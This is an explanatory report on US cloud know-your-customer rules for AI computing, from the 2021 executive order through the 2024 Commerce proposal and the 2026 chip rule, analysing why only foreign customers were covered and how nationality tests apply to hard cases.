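# Why US cloud identity rules for AI computing covered foreign customers only

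## Background: rented computing power and the rules about who rents it

Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing require companies that rent out computers to establish who their customers are. The United States has worked on such rules since January 2021, when President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose them as a defense against foreign hackers who rented American servers. In January 2024 the department published a draft that would also require cloud companies to report any foreign customer whose rental could be used to train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. Both duties covered only foreign customers, so a provider would not have had to report an American company that rented the same machines for the same work.

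The draft has not become binding law. An export control did take effect in November 2026. It requires licenses for AI chips in data centers that serve certain foreign companies. Like the draft, it sorts customers by nationality, based on where they or their parent companies are headquartered.

### Cloud providers, resellers and training runs

A cloud provider owns data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers, and rents out their use over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers. Some customers rent finished programs, such as e-mail (software as a service), and others rent a ready-made environment for building programs (platform as a service). The American rules concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage or networking and run software of their own choice on it, while the provider maintains the machines.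 The Department of Commerce's draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), reports that many of the people officials consulted wanted the broadest possible definition of a US provider, to catch as much hacking as possible, while others wanted a narrow one that would spare companies selling only platforms or software.

A reseller holds an account with a provider and rents some or all of the capacity to its own customers. The provider deals with the reseller and may know nothing about those customers. The Commerce Department was particularly worried about foreign resellers because they might keep no identity records, which would leave investigators with nothing to collect even if they had a court order.

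A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed the model examples (mostly text, for a language model), measure the error in its predictions, adjust every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeat the process with new examples. Engineers measure this work in arithmetic operations and usually call the capacity to perform them "compute."

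A large training run needs thousands of chips at once. A data-center AI chip of the generation that Nvidia introduced in 2022 sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training. For a run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), one such chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years. Thirty thousand of them working in parallel would finish in a little over three months. A large model also needs more memory than one chip has. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up 16 trillion bytes, 200 times what a chip with 80 billion bytes of memory can hold. Newer chips are faster and have more memory, but developers have used much of the gain to train larger models. Because the chips have to exchange results at every step, they usually sit close together, in one data center or a few tightly linked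 ones, and work as a single machine.

Few organizations own a machine of that size, and many AI developers rent. The provider reserves the chips for weeks or months, connects them, meters their use and bills the customer, so it knows how many are running, for how long and how heavily they are used. It knows less about what they are computing, because the software belongs to the customer.

A cloud provider may also know less than one would expect about who its customer is. When Commerce asked about current practice, commenters replied that providers collected no uniform set of information before opening an account, though they normally required an e-mail address and a means of payment. A hacker who needs one server for a weekend can supply both under a false name. An order for thirty thousand chips involves a negotiated contract, but the signer may be a shell company or a reseller rather than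 the eventual user.

### Know your customer, from banks to the cloud

The phrase "know your customer", or KYC, comes from finance. American banks have had to keep records for investigators since 1970, and in the Patriot Act of 2001 Congress had the Treasury require them to identify everyone who opens an account. The bank asks for a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number, and checks the answers against sources such as a passport, a driver's license or a credit agency's file. It keeps the record for years after the account closes. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, meaning each individual who owns at least 25 percent of it and someone who controls it. Banks must also report transactions that look suspicious. They pay for this work themselves, and the government can use the records in later investigations.

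Commerce openly borrowed this model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, announced the draft in a press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). In it, officials pointed to similar KYC duties that help companies in other industries deal with fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism. The main procedure, a "customer identification program" that each provider would have to write and follow, took its name from banking. Banks must verify their American customers as well as their foreign ones, but the draft did not carry over the duty to verify Americans.

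### What binds a company

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It binds officials, but a later president can revoke it. It cannot create powers that neither the Constitution nor Congress has granted, so orders cite the statutes that authorize them. The main statute for the cloud rules was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad.

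Some orders under IEEPA apply directly to private parties. In Executive Order 13694 of 1 April 2015, for example, President Barack Obama both declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks and froze the property of certain attackers. In the cloud orders, the president instead instructed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations, and cloud companies had no obligations under the orders until the department completed those regulations.

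Departments usually make regulations through the process Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. As the Office of the Federal Register explains, an agency must give notice of a proposed rule, take comments from the public and respond to them in the final rule. It cannot enforce a rule that it has not published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and a rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. An agency that has not yet drafted a rule may first issue an advance notice, which consists mainly of questions. Companies read advance notices and proposed rules to learn what may be coming, but only the final rule is binding.

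An agency can act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which Newman, in *The Essential Guide to the Regulatory Process*, defines as one that the agency publishes as final from the start while inviting comments. Such a rule can bind companies before anyone outside government has commented on it. BIS can move especially fast on export controls because Congress has exempted them from most of the usual procedure.

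### From the first order to the 2026 rule

Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the "2021 order", on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Relying on the emergency declared in 2015, he directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. Commerce would also gain the power to restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in particular foreign countries, after finding that they had misused American cloud services.

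The Biden administration kept the order. On 24 September 2021 the Department of Commerce published an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), and gave the public until 25 October to respond. The department asked which documents should count as proof of identity, whether providers knew the true users behind their resellers, how European and Californian privacy law would affect the records, and how it should check that companies complied.

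The department received 21 comments. According to its later summary, commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, including Americans, although some predicted that capable hackers would get around any check. Most wanted officials to weigh the costs, which they expected to be substantial. Some asked to be allowed to check risky customers more thoroughly than safe ones. A few warned that the power to shut out foreign accounts would lead customers abroad to move to providers based outside the United States.

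More than two years passed before a draft appeared. In the meantime, on 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the "2023 AI order"), and two of its provisions extended the planned cloud rules to cover more. US providers would have to make their foreign resellers verify customers too. They would also have to send Commerce a notice (the "training report") when a foreign person did business with them to train a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks.

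Commerce then combined both presidents' instructions in one text. The "2024 proposal" appeared in the *Federal Register* on 29 January 2024, three years and ten days after the first order, under the tracking number RIN 0694-AJ35. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. At the end of that year, the department still planned to finish the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reproduced highlights of the fall edition of the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly catalog of planned regulations, which listed the cloud identity rule at the final stage.

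Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but left his own 2021 order in place.

The next binding step came from a different body of law, the export control regulations. On 19 November 2026 BIS amended them with an interim final rule, the "2026 remote-access rule", which restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, the rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. None of the changes the firm lists would put the 2024 proposal into effect.

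### Legal status at the end of 2026

The emergency behind the 2021 order is still in force. An emergency of this kind lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Trump renewed this one for a year from 1 April 2026 in the White House notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March. The notice lists the orders issued under the emergency and marks the 2023 AI order as revoked. It does not mark the 2021 order as revoked, so that order was still in force in March 2026, and no later revocation has been found.

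There is less evidence about the status of the 2024 proposal. No final rule under its tracking number has been found, nor has a notice of withdrawal, so it remains unconfirmed whether Commerce has formally dropped it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, but this is based on a copy from March 2025.

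Later signs suggest that the department set the project aside. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) gave highlights of the spring 2025 agenda, and the rule was no longer listed among either the proposed or the final rules. This evidence is limited because agencies can move a dormant project to a separate category of long-term actions, on which they expect to take no step within twelve months, and the highlights did not include that category. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 does not mention the rule either. Its three entries for BIS concern AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. But the statement covers only what the department considers most important, so work on a minor rule could be continuing without being mentioned there.

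The spring 2025 list includes a planned rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services" in the technology supply chain, which could be confused with the identity rule. It belongs to a program that deals with technology from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries, whereas the identity rule deals with customers. It is unlikely to be the identity rule under a new name, because the fall 2024 list included both the identity rule and a similar supply chain entry.

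On the available evidence, no American cloud provider has to run a customer identification program or file a training report under the 2024 proposal. Identity checks on foreign customers would be easier to revive, because a presidential order still authorizes them and Commerce could in principle complete that part of the rule at any time. The training report requirement came from the 2023 AI order, which has been revoked, so it would need a new instruction from the president or some other legal basis.

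## Why the first order named only foreign customers

Two things partly explain why the 2021 order named only foreign customers. The hackers officials wanted to catch worked from abroad, so a rule about foreign customers seemed a natural response. Trump also issued the order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents power over dealings with foreigners but very little over dealings among Americans. The hackers' location was, however, a poor reason for leaving Americans out.

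### Servers rented for a weekend

In *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, Trump described foreign hackers who used rented American servers to steal intellectual property and sensitive data and to attack critical infrastructure. Their speed made them hard to catch. Suppose someone abroad rents a server in Virginia on Friday, uses it to break into a hospital's network on Saturday and cancels the rental on Sunday. The hospital's logs show only an address belonging to a cloud company. Investigators must use legal process, such as a subpoena or court order, to get the account records from that company. By the time the records arrive, the hacker has destroyed the evidence and rented another server.

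According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, hackers also rent American virtual private servers (slices of a physical machine that each behave like a separate computer) to make foreign traffic look domestic. The paper mentions a criminal market in stolen cloud logins, often for dormant accounts. Hackers who buy these logins don't need to open accounts of their own.

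To improve the records, Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to keep each foreign customer's name, address and national identification number, the means and source of payment, an e-mail address and telephone number, and the internet address and time of each login. These records were meant to deter hackers from renting American servers and to help investigators trace those who did. In its 2024 proposal, the department added that the hackers' quick moves also made it harder for officials to identify victims and help them defend their networks.

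Two months after the order, General Paul Nakasone explained to senators why American intelligence agencies could not watch the rented servers. He led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the military's Cyber Command. The senators were asking about two large intrusions, one through a tampered update to SolarWinds software and the other through flaws in Microsoft's e-mail servers. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command* (2021), Nakasone called hackers' use of American infrastructure a "blind spot." His agencies operate outside the country, while the FBI and other civilian authorities handle surveillance inside it. A hacker can come in through an American internet company, carry out an operation and remove the infrastructure used for it before anyone obtains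 a warrant.

Nakasone mentioned several possible responses, including laws on how well companies know who their customers are, and he did not limit that idea to foreign customers. He also told the senators that the problem was at the heart of the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. In April, he stressed that he wanted no new legal powers for either of his agencies, according to Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021). His testimony came too late to shape Trump's order, but it helps explain the appeal of customer records. If providers keep them, investigators can fill part of the gap without intelligence agencies monitoring American networks.

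### How far the threat explains the limit

Officials cared about rented servers and the foreigners who rented them because of the threat from foreign hackers. But checking only foreign customers would not necessarily catch those hackers, because a hacker can pretend to be American.

Renting a server in Virginia hides a hacker's location from the victim. Hiding it from the provider takes a little more, such as an American address and phone number and a working payment card. If providers demand documents only from customers who appear foreign, a hacker who appears American doesn't have to show any.

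The president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of technology and telecommunications executives, studied the problem at the White House's request. Its draft report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), found no fast and accurate way to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones across large numbers of routine online sales. Investigators can more often identify an attacker after the fact, but this is slow and expensive. NSTAC concluded that requirements aimed at foreigners would give hackers even more reason to pose as Americans, and that the checks in Trump's order would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

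Experts who briefed the committee listed ways to pose as an American customer, including hijacked American internet addresses, virtual private networks (which route traffic through another location), internet telephone numbers and American postal addresses. Hackers backed by foreign governments worried investigators most and were also the most likely to succeed at this. Some briefers expected identity checks to enlarge the market for stolen identities. They also pointed out that the abuser was often a foreign reseller's customer, whom the planned requirements did not clearly cover. The 2023 AI order addressed that gap about a month after the committee approved its report.

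Singling out foreigners also created diplomatic risks. Briefers warned NSTAC that Europeans might see the checks as a new American surveillance program that discriminated against them, and that foreign customers might move to Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei.

The committee had a stake in the question, since large cloud companies were helping to decide whether cloud companies should face a costly new duty. According to the minutes of its September 2023 meeting, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), a Microsoft executive chaired the committee, and executives from Amazon and Broadcom led the subcommittee that produced the report. The White House had also asked for a study of voluntary measures, which made a recommendation for mandatory ones less likely. The committee also had little evidence. It relied on briefings and received no rigorous study of policies that try to separate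 foreign abusers from domestic ones. Some government briefers thought the checks would make threats easier to monitor, while another said there were no data on whether they would help.

Still, the point that a capable hacker can pass as American holds whatever the committee's motives. Officials proposed the checks because these hackers were good at avoiding detection. The committee preferred better fraud detection and shared security practices, which work against abusers of any nationality, and did not use this point to argue for checking Americans too.

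A check on foreign customers alone would have produced records on people who signed up honestly or carelessly, and it would have made determined hackers spend time and money to pose as Americans. But a check on every customer would have done the same and also made posing as an American harder. Officials who thought only about catching hackers would have had little reason to limit the check to foreigners. They might have limited it to save money or to protect Americans' privacy, and Trump did tell the department to avoid placing an undue burden on providers. He gave neither cost nor Americans' privacy as a reason for the foreign limit in his findings, though.

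In the order's findings, Trump wrote that providers must verify the identity of "persons" who obtain accounts, but his instruction to the department covers only "a foreign person." The difference may be loose drafting, since the sentence in the findings begins with the aim of deterring foreign hackers. It is also consistent with lawyers having narrowed a broad aim to fit a more limited legal power.

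### What a president can require under IEEPA

The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter limits that power. A president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then use the power only against that threat, and must make a new declaration to use it against a new one.

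The emergency behind the cloud rules concerned foreign cyberattacks, which probably explains why the training report in the 2023 AI order covered models that could be used in cyberattacks, rather than large models in general. To act under IEEPA on another danger from AI, Biden would have needed to declare another emergency.

Once an emergency has been declared, the president may regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has any interest. The Treasury's sanctions rules have long treated contracts and services as property. The transaction must involve a foreign interest, but the president can impose the rules on anyone under American jurisdiction, including an American company.

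A separate provision lets the president require any person to keep a full record of a transaction that falls under these powers, and to give the government complete information about it before, during or after the transaction. Willful violations of rules under IEEPA can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

A cloud company in Seattle might rent identical servers to a firm in Berlin and a firm in Ohio. The German firm's contract gives a foreign national an interest in the transaction, so a president who has declared the required emergency can order the cloud company to record who that customer is. The Ohio firm's contract ordinarily involves no foreign interest, so the president could require the company to identify that firm only on the grounds that it might not really be American.

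The text of the statute gives some support for such a duty. Its provision on records also lets a president demand information that is "otherwise necessary to enforce" the regulation of foreign transactions. A provider cannot identify its foreign customers without learning something about all of them, so the government could argue that it has to make providers question everyone. The Department of Commerce recognized this problem in 2021, when it asked the public whether checks on foreign customers would in practice have to extend to all customers.

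The argument weakens once the Seattle company confirms that the Ohio firm is American. Keeping that firm's identity documents and login records for years afterward would do little to enforce a rule about foreigners. No cloud rule has taken effect under the 2021 order, so no court has had to decide how broadly the provision applies.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a case about tariffs that Trump had imposed on imports from nearly every country. Six of the nine justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, in part because IEEPA's long list of powers does not include tariffs.

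That reasoning is unlikely to undermine a requirement to keep records on foreign customers, because Congress wrote record-keeping into the statute. It gives less support to using IEEPA to require identity checks on Americans. The majority described the listed powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." The Seattle company is engaged in foreign commerce when it rents to a customer in Berlin, but not when it rents to one in Ohio. The remark only suggests this limit, since the case was about imports and the Supreme Court declined to define the full extent of the president's power even over those.

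Three of the six justices also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress to exercise a power of exceptional consequence. It is unclear whether they would count identity checks on American cloud customers as such a power. The ruling came five years after the 2021 order and so could not have influenced its drafters, but officials would have to consider it if they wanted to extend the checks to Americans now.

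### Two statutes without a foreign limit

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to American companies whether or not they deal with foreigners. A president can use it to steer industry toward military needs, for example by making manufacturers fill defense orders first. The government can also use it to demand reports and records from any person when it needs them to administer the act, including to study whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS has long used this power to survey industries. In the 2023 AI order, Biden relied on the act to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government, whatever their nationality, but he relied on IEEPA for the reports on foreign cloud customers.

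The Defense Production Act probably could not also have supported identity checks on cloud customers. Officials can learn something about the country's industrial capacity from a report on who is training the largest models, but almost nothing from the name and address of every small business that rents a server. The act's power to collect information was also not designed for catching hackers. Some people criticized even the reporting requirement for AI developers because they thought Biden had stretched a law about production to cover the oversight of technology.

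The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what cloud companies may tell the government. It applies to companies that offer the public "remote computing services," meaning computer storage or processing over a communications network, which includes rented cloud servers. These companies may not knowingly give a government agency records about a customer unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent, an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, or legal process. A subpoena is enough to obtain basic facts about a customer, including name and address, session times, the network address used, and the means and source of payment.

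The records that Trump wanted providers to keep closely match this list, and his order uses the same phrase, "means and source of payment." With these records on file, investigators who served a subpoena would get useful information. The order did not change how investigators obtain the records, and a company does not disclose a record by keeping it. The Stored Communications Act therefore does little to explain why the identity checks left out Americans.

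The privacy law matters more for the training report, in which a provider would send a customer's identity to the Commerce Department without waiting for a subpoena. The law protects customers of every nationality, so even a report on a foreign customer might be unlawful. The government could answer that IEEPA expressly allows it to demand information about foreign transactions, though a court might not agree that this overrides the privacy law. The government could not rely on that power for a report on an American customer and would have to find another.

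### The argument from legal authority

The law alone may explain why the order covered only foreign customers. A president who acts without Congress needs an existing statute to bind private companies. Trump chose IEEPA, which requires a threat from abroad and a transaction that involves a foreign interest. When an American rents from an American provider, the transaction normally involves no such interest. If no other statute allowed the president to require identity checks on American cloud customers, the order could cover only foreign ones, whatever its drafters would have preferred.

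Much of this argument is sound. Trump said the order provided authority for record-keeping on "foreign transactions." The comparison with banking also supports the argument, because Congress passed a law on bank customers and banks have to verify Americans as well as foreigners.

However, the order is narrower than the statute required. IEEPA requires only that a foreign national have some interest in the transaction. The order's definition of a US person, which the Department of Commerce quoted in 2021, includes anyone located in the United States and any company organized under American law. A Chinese citizen who rents a server from a hotel room in Chicago is therefore a US person, and so is a Delaware company with only foreign owners. The order left out these customers, although the drafters could probably have covered them because both rentals could involve a foreign interest.

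The 2021 order's definition of a "United States person" may come from Obama's 2015 order, which has a nearly identical one. The 2015 order uses the definition to identify who must freeze a hacker's property if they hold any. A broad definition is useful there because it puts more people under that duty. In the 2021 order, the same breadth left more customers outside the identity checks.

One can also object that using IEEPA was a policy choice. Officials who see the problem as foreign hacking will turn to a law about foreign threats. Had they seen it as the anonymous use of powerful computers, they could have drafted a bill covering every customer and asked Congress to pass it. On this view, the rules were limited to foreign customers because of how officials defined the problem, which also led them to choose IEEPA.

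Congress had passed no know-your-customer law for cloud companies, and Trump, with one day left in office, could not wait for one. His only realistic choices were a rule for foreign customers or no rule. This is a good defense of the 2021 order, but a weaker one of the Biden administration's decision to keep the limit, since that administration had three years to ask Congress for broader powers before it published the 2024 proposal. It is unclear whether it did.

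The reply is weakest for the training report, because Biden had a second statute to consider, which Trump did not clearly have when he ordered the identity checks. By October 2023, Biden was already using the Defense Production Act to get reports from American developers, and he could have tried to use it to get cloud providers' reports on their large American customers as well. His lawyers may have doubted that the act reached that far, or officials may have thought the developers' own reports were enough.

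## Who counts as a foreign customer

The 2021 order did not cover a company formed in the United States, even one with only foreign owners. In the 2024 proposal, Commerce kept the order's definition of an American but also told providers to look at the people who own or run a corporate customer. An account could fall under the rule because of the customer's nationality or that of its owners or managers. This settles most ordinary cases but leaves the status of some important customers uncertain, including the American subsidiaries of large Chinese companies.

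### The definitions

Section 7.301 of the proposal, which AGORA reproduces, contains the definitions. A "person" is an individual or an entity, such as a company, partnership or trust. A US person is any of the following:

- a US citizen
- a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder)
- an entity organized under the law of the United States or of any jurisdiction within it, including the entity's foreign branches
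- "any person located in the United States"

Meeting any one of these conditions is enough to be a US person. A citizen remains a US person after moving abroad, and a tourist is one while visiting the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person. A customer is whoever contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account, and a foreign customer is one who is not a US person.

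A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over a customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. "Individual" means a human being, so a company, an investment fund or a government cannot be a beneficial owner. If five investors in Beijing each hold a fifth of a Delaware company, none of them meets the 25 percent threshold. One might still qualify through substantial control, but Commerce left that phrase undefined and asked the public what it should mean.

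The idea of checking a customer's owners came from the Department of Commerce. It reasoned that the 2021 order requires providers to identify foreign persons who obtain accounts, and that the order defines "person" to include entities. But an instruction to identify a company does not obviously require identifying its shareholders.

Under section 7.302, a provider must determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the account falls outside the rule. If any beneficial owner is foreign, the provider must identify that owner and verify their identity. The rule therefore covers the account of an American company with a foreign beneficial owner, even though the company is not a "foreign customer" as defined.

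The same definition of a US person determines which sellers have duties. A US provider is any US person that offers infrastructure as a service. An American reseller counts as a US provider and has the same duties as the company it buys from. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account to supply a third party, and it has duties only through its US provider.

Commerce left the foreign subsidiaries of US providers out of the proposed rule. An American cloud company's Frankfurt branch counts as a US provider because it is part of the company, but its German subsidiary does not because it is a separate company under German law. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including subsidiaries would exceed the order, and Commerce agreed. It stated the exclusion in its explanation of the proposal, but the definition itself mentions only branches. Morrison Foerster's client briefing, *BIS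 Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that BIS might clarify the point later.

It is also unclear when a company is "located" in the United States. According to the law firm Steptoe, the phrase may cover a wide range of non-American companies with activities or operations in the country. On that reading, a Shenzhen company with a sales office in San Jose is a US person when it rents servers. A Chinese cloud company that runs a data center in Virginia would be a US provider and would have to check its own foreign customers. On a narrower reading, a company is located only where it has its main office. The law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes the definition as similar to the one in the export control regulations.

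### Hard cases: individuals

A Chinese graduate student who rents cloud chips while living in Boston is a US person, whatever her visa or length of stay. If she spends the summer in Wuhan and keeps using the account, she becomes a foreign person under the definition, but it is unclear whether her provider has to do anything. The provider must periodically confirm the information customers gave it, which might reveal the move months later. Commerce asked whether providers should request identifying information again when a foreign person logs in to an account idle for more than two years, but it did not address accounts in constant use.

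An American in Shanghai who rents servers is a US person because he is a citizen, although his internet address may make the provider suspect he is foreign. If he signs the contract on behalf of a Chinese employer, the customer is the employer and is therefore foreign.

The proposal treats people as American if they qualify by either legal status or location. It therefore covers neither a foreign student living in the United States nor an American in Shanghai. A rule based only on citizenship and permanent residence would have covered the student, and one based only on location would have covered the American. The proposal's definition fits the aim of not burdening Americans and people living among them, but it also gives a foreign hacker two ways to qualify as American.

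The proposal is least clear about an American who opens an account for a friend in another country. The American is the customer, because he signed the contract, and the friend does not own or control him. Commerce explained that providers need not verify accounts opened "by or on behalf of a U.S. person," which would exempt this account. But the proposed regulation exempts an account opened "for use by that U.S. person," and this one is for the friend's use.

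If the friend pays for access, the American may count as a reseller. Commerce said that verification would be necessary if someone resold all or part of an American's account to a foreign person. Read literally, the rule might then require the American to write a customer identification program for his one customer. It might require this even if he gave the access away, because the definition of the service includes "complimentary" offerings. Commerce probably did not intend this. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, asked Commerce to count accounts as reseller accounts only when customers bought the service for resale with the provider's express permission. That would exempt the American in this example, but also people who resell access secretly.

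### Hard cases: companies

Suppose a Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders forms a subsidiary in Delaware, and the subsidiary rents ten thousand chips. The subsidiary is a US person. Its only shareholder is its parent, which is not an individual, and no individual holds 25 percent of the parent. The identity rule therefore does not cover the account unless someone abroad exercises substantial control over the subsidiary.

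The parent's chief executive in Shenzhen is the obvious candidate for the person with "substantial control" over the subsidiary. A 2022 Treasury rule on company ownership uses the same phrase to cover a company's senior officers and anyone with authority to appoint or remove them. If Commerce had adopted that meaning, the chief executive would probably qualify and the provider would have to identify him. On a narrower reading, only the manager who runs the subsidiary counts. If she lives in California, she is a US person whatever her citizenship, and the provider has no foreigner to identify.

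A subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company raises the same problem. The Chinese government may own all of it through the parent, but a government is not an individual, so the provider would again have to find a particular official or executive with substantial control. The separate duty to report large training runs is broader, because it includes transactions made on behalf of a foreign person.

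If the company's founder lives in Hangzhou and holds 30 percent of the subsidiary, he is a foreign beneficial owner and the account falls under the rule. If he instead holds 30 percent of the parent, which owns all of the subsidiary, he has the same 30 percent indirectly. The rules for banks specify whether indirect holdings count, but the proposal does not. Indirect holdings presumably should count, since otherwise anyone could avoid the rule by placing one more company between himself and the customer.

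Indirect holdings can also be hard to calculate. If the founder owns 30 percent of the parent and the parent owns 80 percent of the subsidiary, multiplying the two gives him 24 percent of the subsidiary, just below the threshold. But if his 30 percent is enough to control the parent, he arguably controls all 80 percent. If he moves to California, he becomes a US person and the account may drop out of the rule, although nothing about the company has changed.

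An American startup can move in the opposite direction. Suppose an investor in Singapore owns 24 of its 100 shares. If the startup buys back five shares from other people, her stake rises to 25.3 percent of the remaining 95, which makes her a foreign beneficial owner even though she bought nothing. If the investor were a Singaporean fund, it could own 60 percent without becoming a beneficial owner, and the provider would have to look for an individual behind it.

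Providers would have to require customers to report new beneficial owners, though the proposal sets no deadline. But once a provider has verified that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rest of the rule no longer applies to the account. Taken literally, this means the customer would not have to report a new foreign owner, even though that change ends its exemption. Commerce seems not to have intended this, since its explanation of the proposal describes the exemption as ending when a foreign beneficial owner joins the account. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that providers had no standard for deciding who owns an American company, short of demanding private ownership records every time.

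The exclusion of foreign subsidiaries matters when a French laboratory rents chips from an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary. The laboratory is foreign, but the subsidiary is not a US provider. If the subsidiary sells capacity on its parent's servers, it is probably a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to require it to verify the laboratory's identity. If the subsidiary owns the servers and keeps them in Dublin, the rule probably doesn't cover the laboratory. The duties apply to services that a US person owns or that operate in the United States, and this service seems to meet neither condition. The American parent arguably owns the service indirectly, but reading the rule that way would undo much of the exclusion.

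Leaving out the servers in Dublin makes some sense for a rule about hackers who want their traffic to look American, but less for a rule about training AI models, because chips in Dublin can train the same model as chips in Virginia.

### Three ways to decide a company's nationality

A government can decide whether a company is foreign by looking at where it incorporated, who owns it, or where it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters. The 2024 proposal starts with incorporation, adds any company located in the United States, and then checks individual owners and controllers. Unlike the 2026 remote-access rule, it does not use headquarters as a separate test.

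The table shows the result of each test for five customers. The ownership column shows only whether an individual abroad holds at least 25 percent of the customer, directly or indirectly.

| Customer | Foreign by incorporation? | Foreign by ownership? | Foreign by headquarters or ultimate parent? | Would the 2024 proposal cover the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company with dispersed shareholders | No | No | Yes | Only if someone abroad has substantial control |
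| The same subsidiary, with a founder in Hangzhou who holds 30 percent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco startup with an investor in Singapore who holds 26 percent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cayman Islands company with American owners, run from San Francisco | Yes | No | No | Probably not, because it is located in the United States |
| British university | Yes | No, it has no shareholders | Yes | Yes |

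A company's place of incorporation is easy to check in a public register, but a foreigner can form a Delaware company quickly and without telling the state who owns it. A test based on ownership makes this workaround less useful, but it requires information that only the customer may have. The result also depends on which owners count. The Treasury's sanctions rules, for example, use a 50 percent threshold and count companies as owners, so they can apply through a chain of ownership even if there is no dominant individual at the end.

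A headquarters test covers the Delaware subsidiary even if the parent's shares are widely held. It works well for large, well-known companies, but badly for shell companies whose real managers are hidden, and not at all for individuals. A company may be able to avoid the test by moving its head office to another country, unless officials look at where the managers actually work.

The focus on individuals suits the original purpose of the checks, which was to find hackers. An investigator wants a person's name, and a shell company often has one or two people behind it. Commerce kept this definition of beneficial ownership when it added the training report to the identity rule, but the definition is less suited to large AI developers. They are more likely to have many shareholders, and officials may care more about which government has influence over a developer than about who holds a quarter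 of its shares.

### A British university and a Chinese military contractor

The definition of a foreign customer does not distinguish between allies and adversaries. A British university and a military contractor in China are both foreign customers, and the proposal requires the same basic information from each, although other laws might restrict the contractor's dealings with American companies. The definition does not exempt governments either, so a British ministry that rented servers would also be a foreign customer.

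Foreign customers could later be treated differently from one another. A provider could check risky customers more thoroughly, and Commerce could shut out particular foreign persons or countries. In judging a country, officials would consider whether it had an evidence-sharing treaty with the United States and how helpful it had been in past investigations. According to Steptoe, the proposal did not name any country to be shut out. Commerce could also exempt particular kinds of accounts or customers on the stated ground of good security practice, but being from a friendly country would not be enough.

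The rules probably treated all foreigners alike at the first step for several reasons. The 2021 order required the Department of Commerce to cover foreign persons in general, and the emergency behind it concerned attacks from abroad rather than from one named country. Investigators often learn where a hacker is from only after an attack, so they would want records on customers who had seemed harmless. And if Commerce had exempted Britain, hackers elsewhere could have used stolen British identities or formed companies in London. Commerce argued similarly when it refused to exempt small providers, saying that attackers could exploit unregulated access even there. This reasoning also counts against exempting Americans, since hackers can pose as American too.

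Critics warned that the uniform treatment would offend allies, whose cooperation against cyberattacks NSTAC considered critical. *Washington demands hyperscalers report foreign users of AI hardware, software*, an article on the technology news site The Stack, described the policy as aimed at China but likely to hit Europe, where researchers and businesses might find it harder to get advanced AI hardware. The proposal would not itself have denied them hardware, so the concern was delays and later restrictions.

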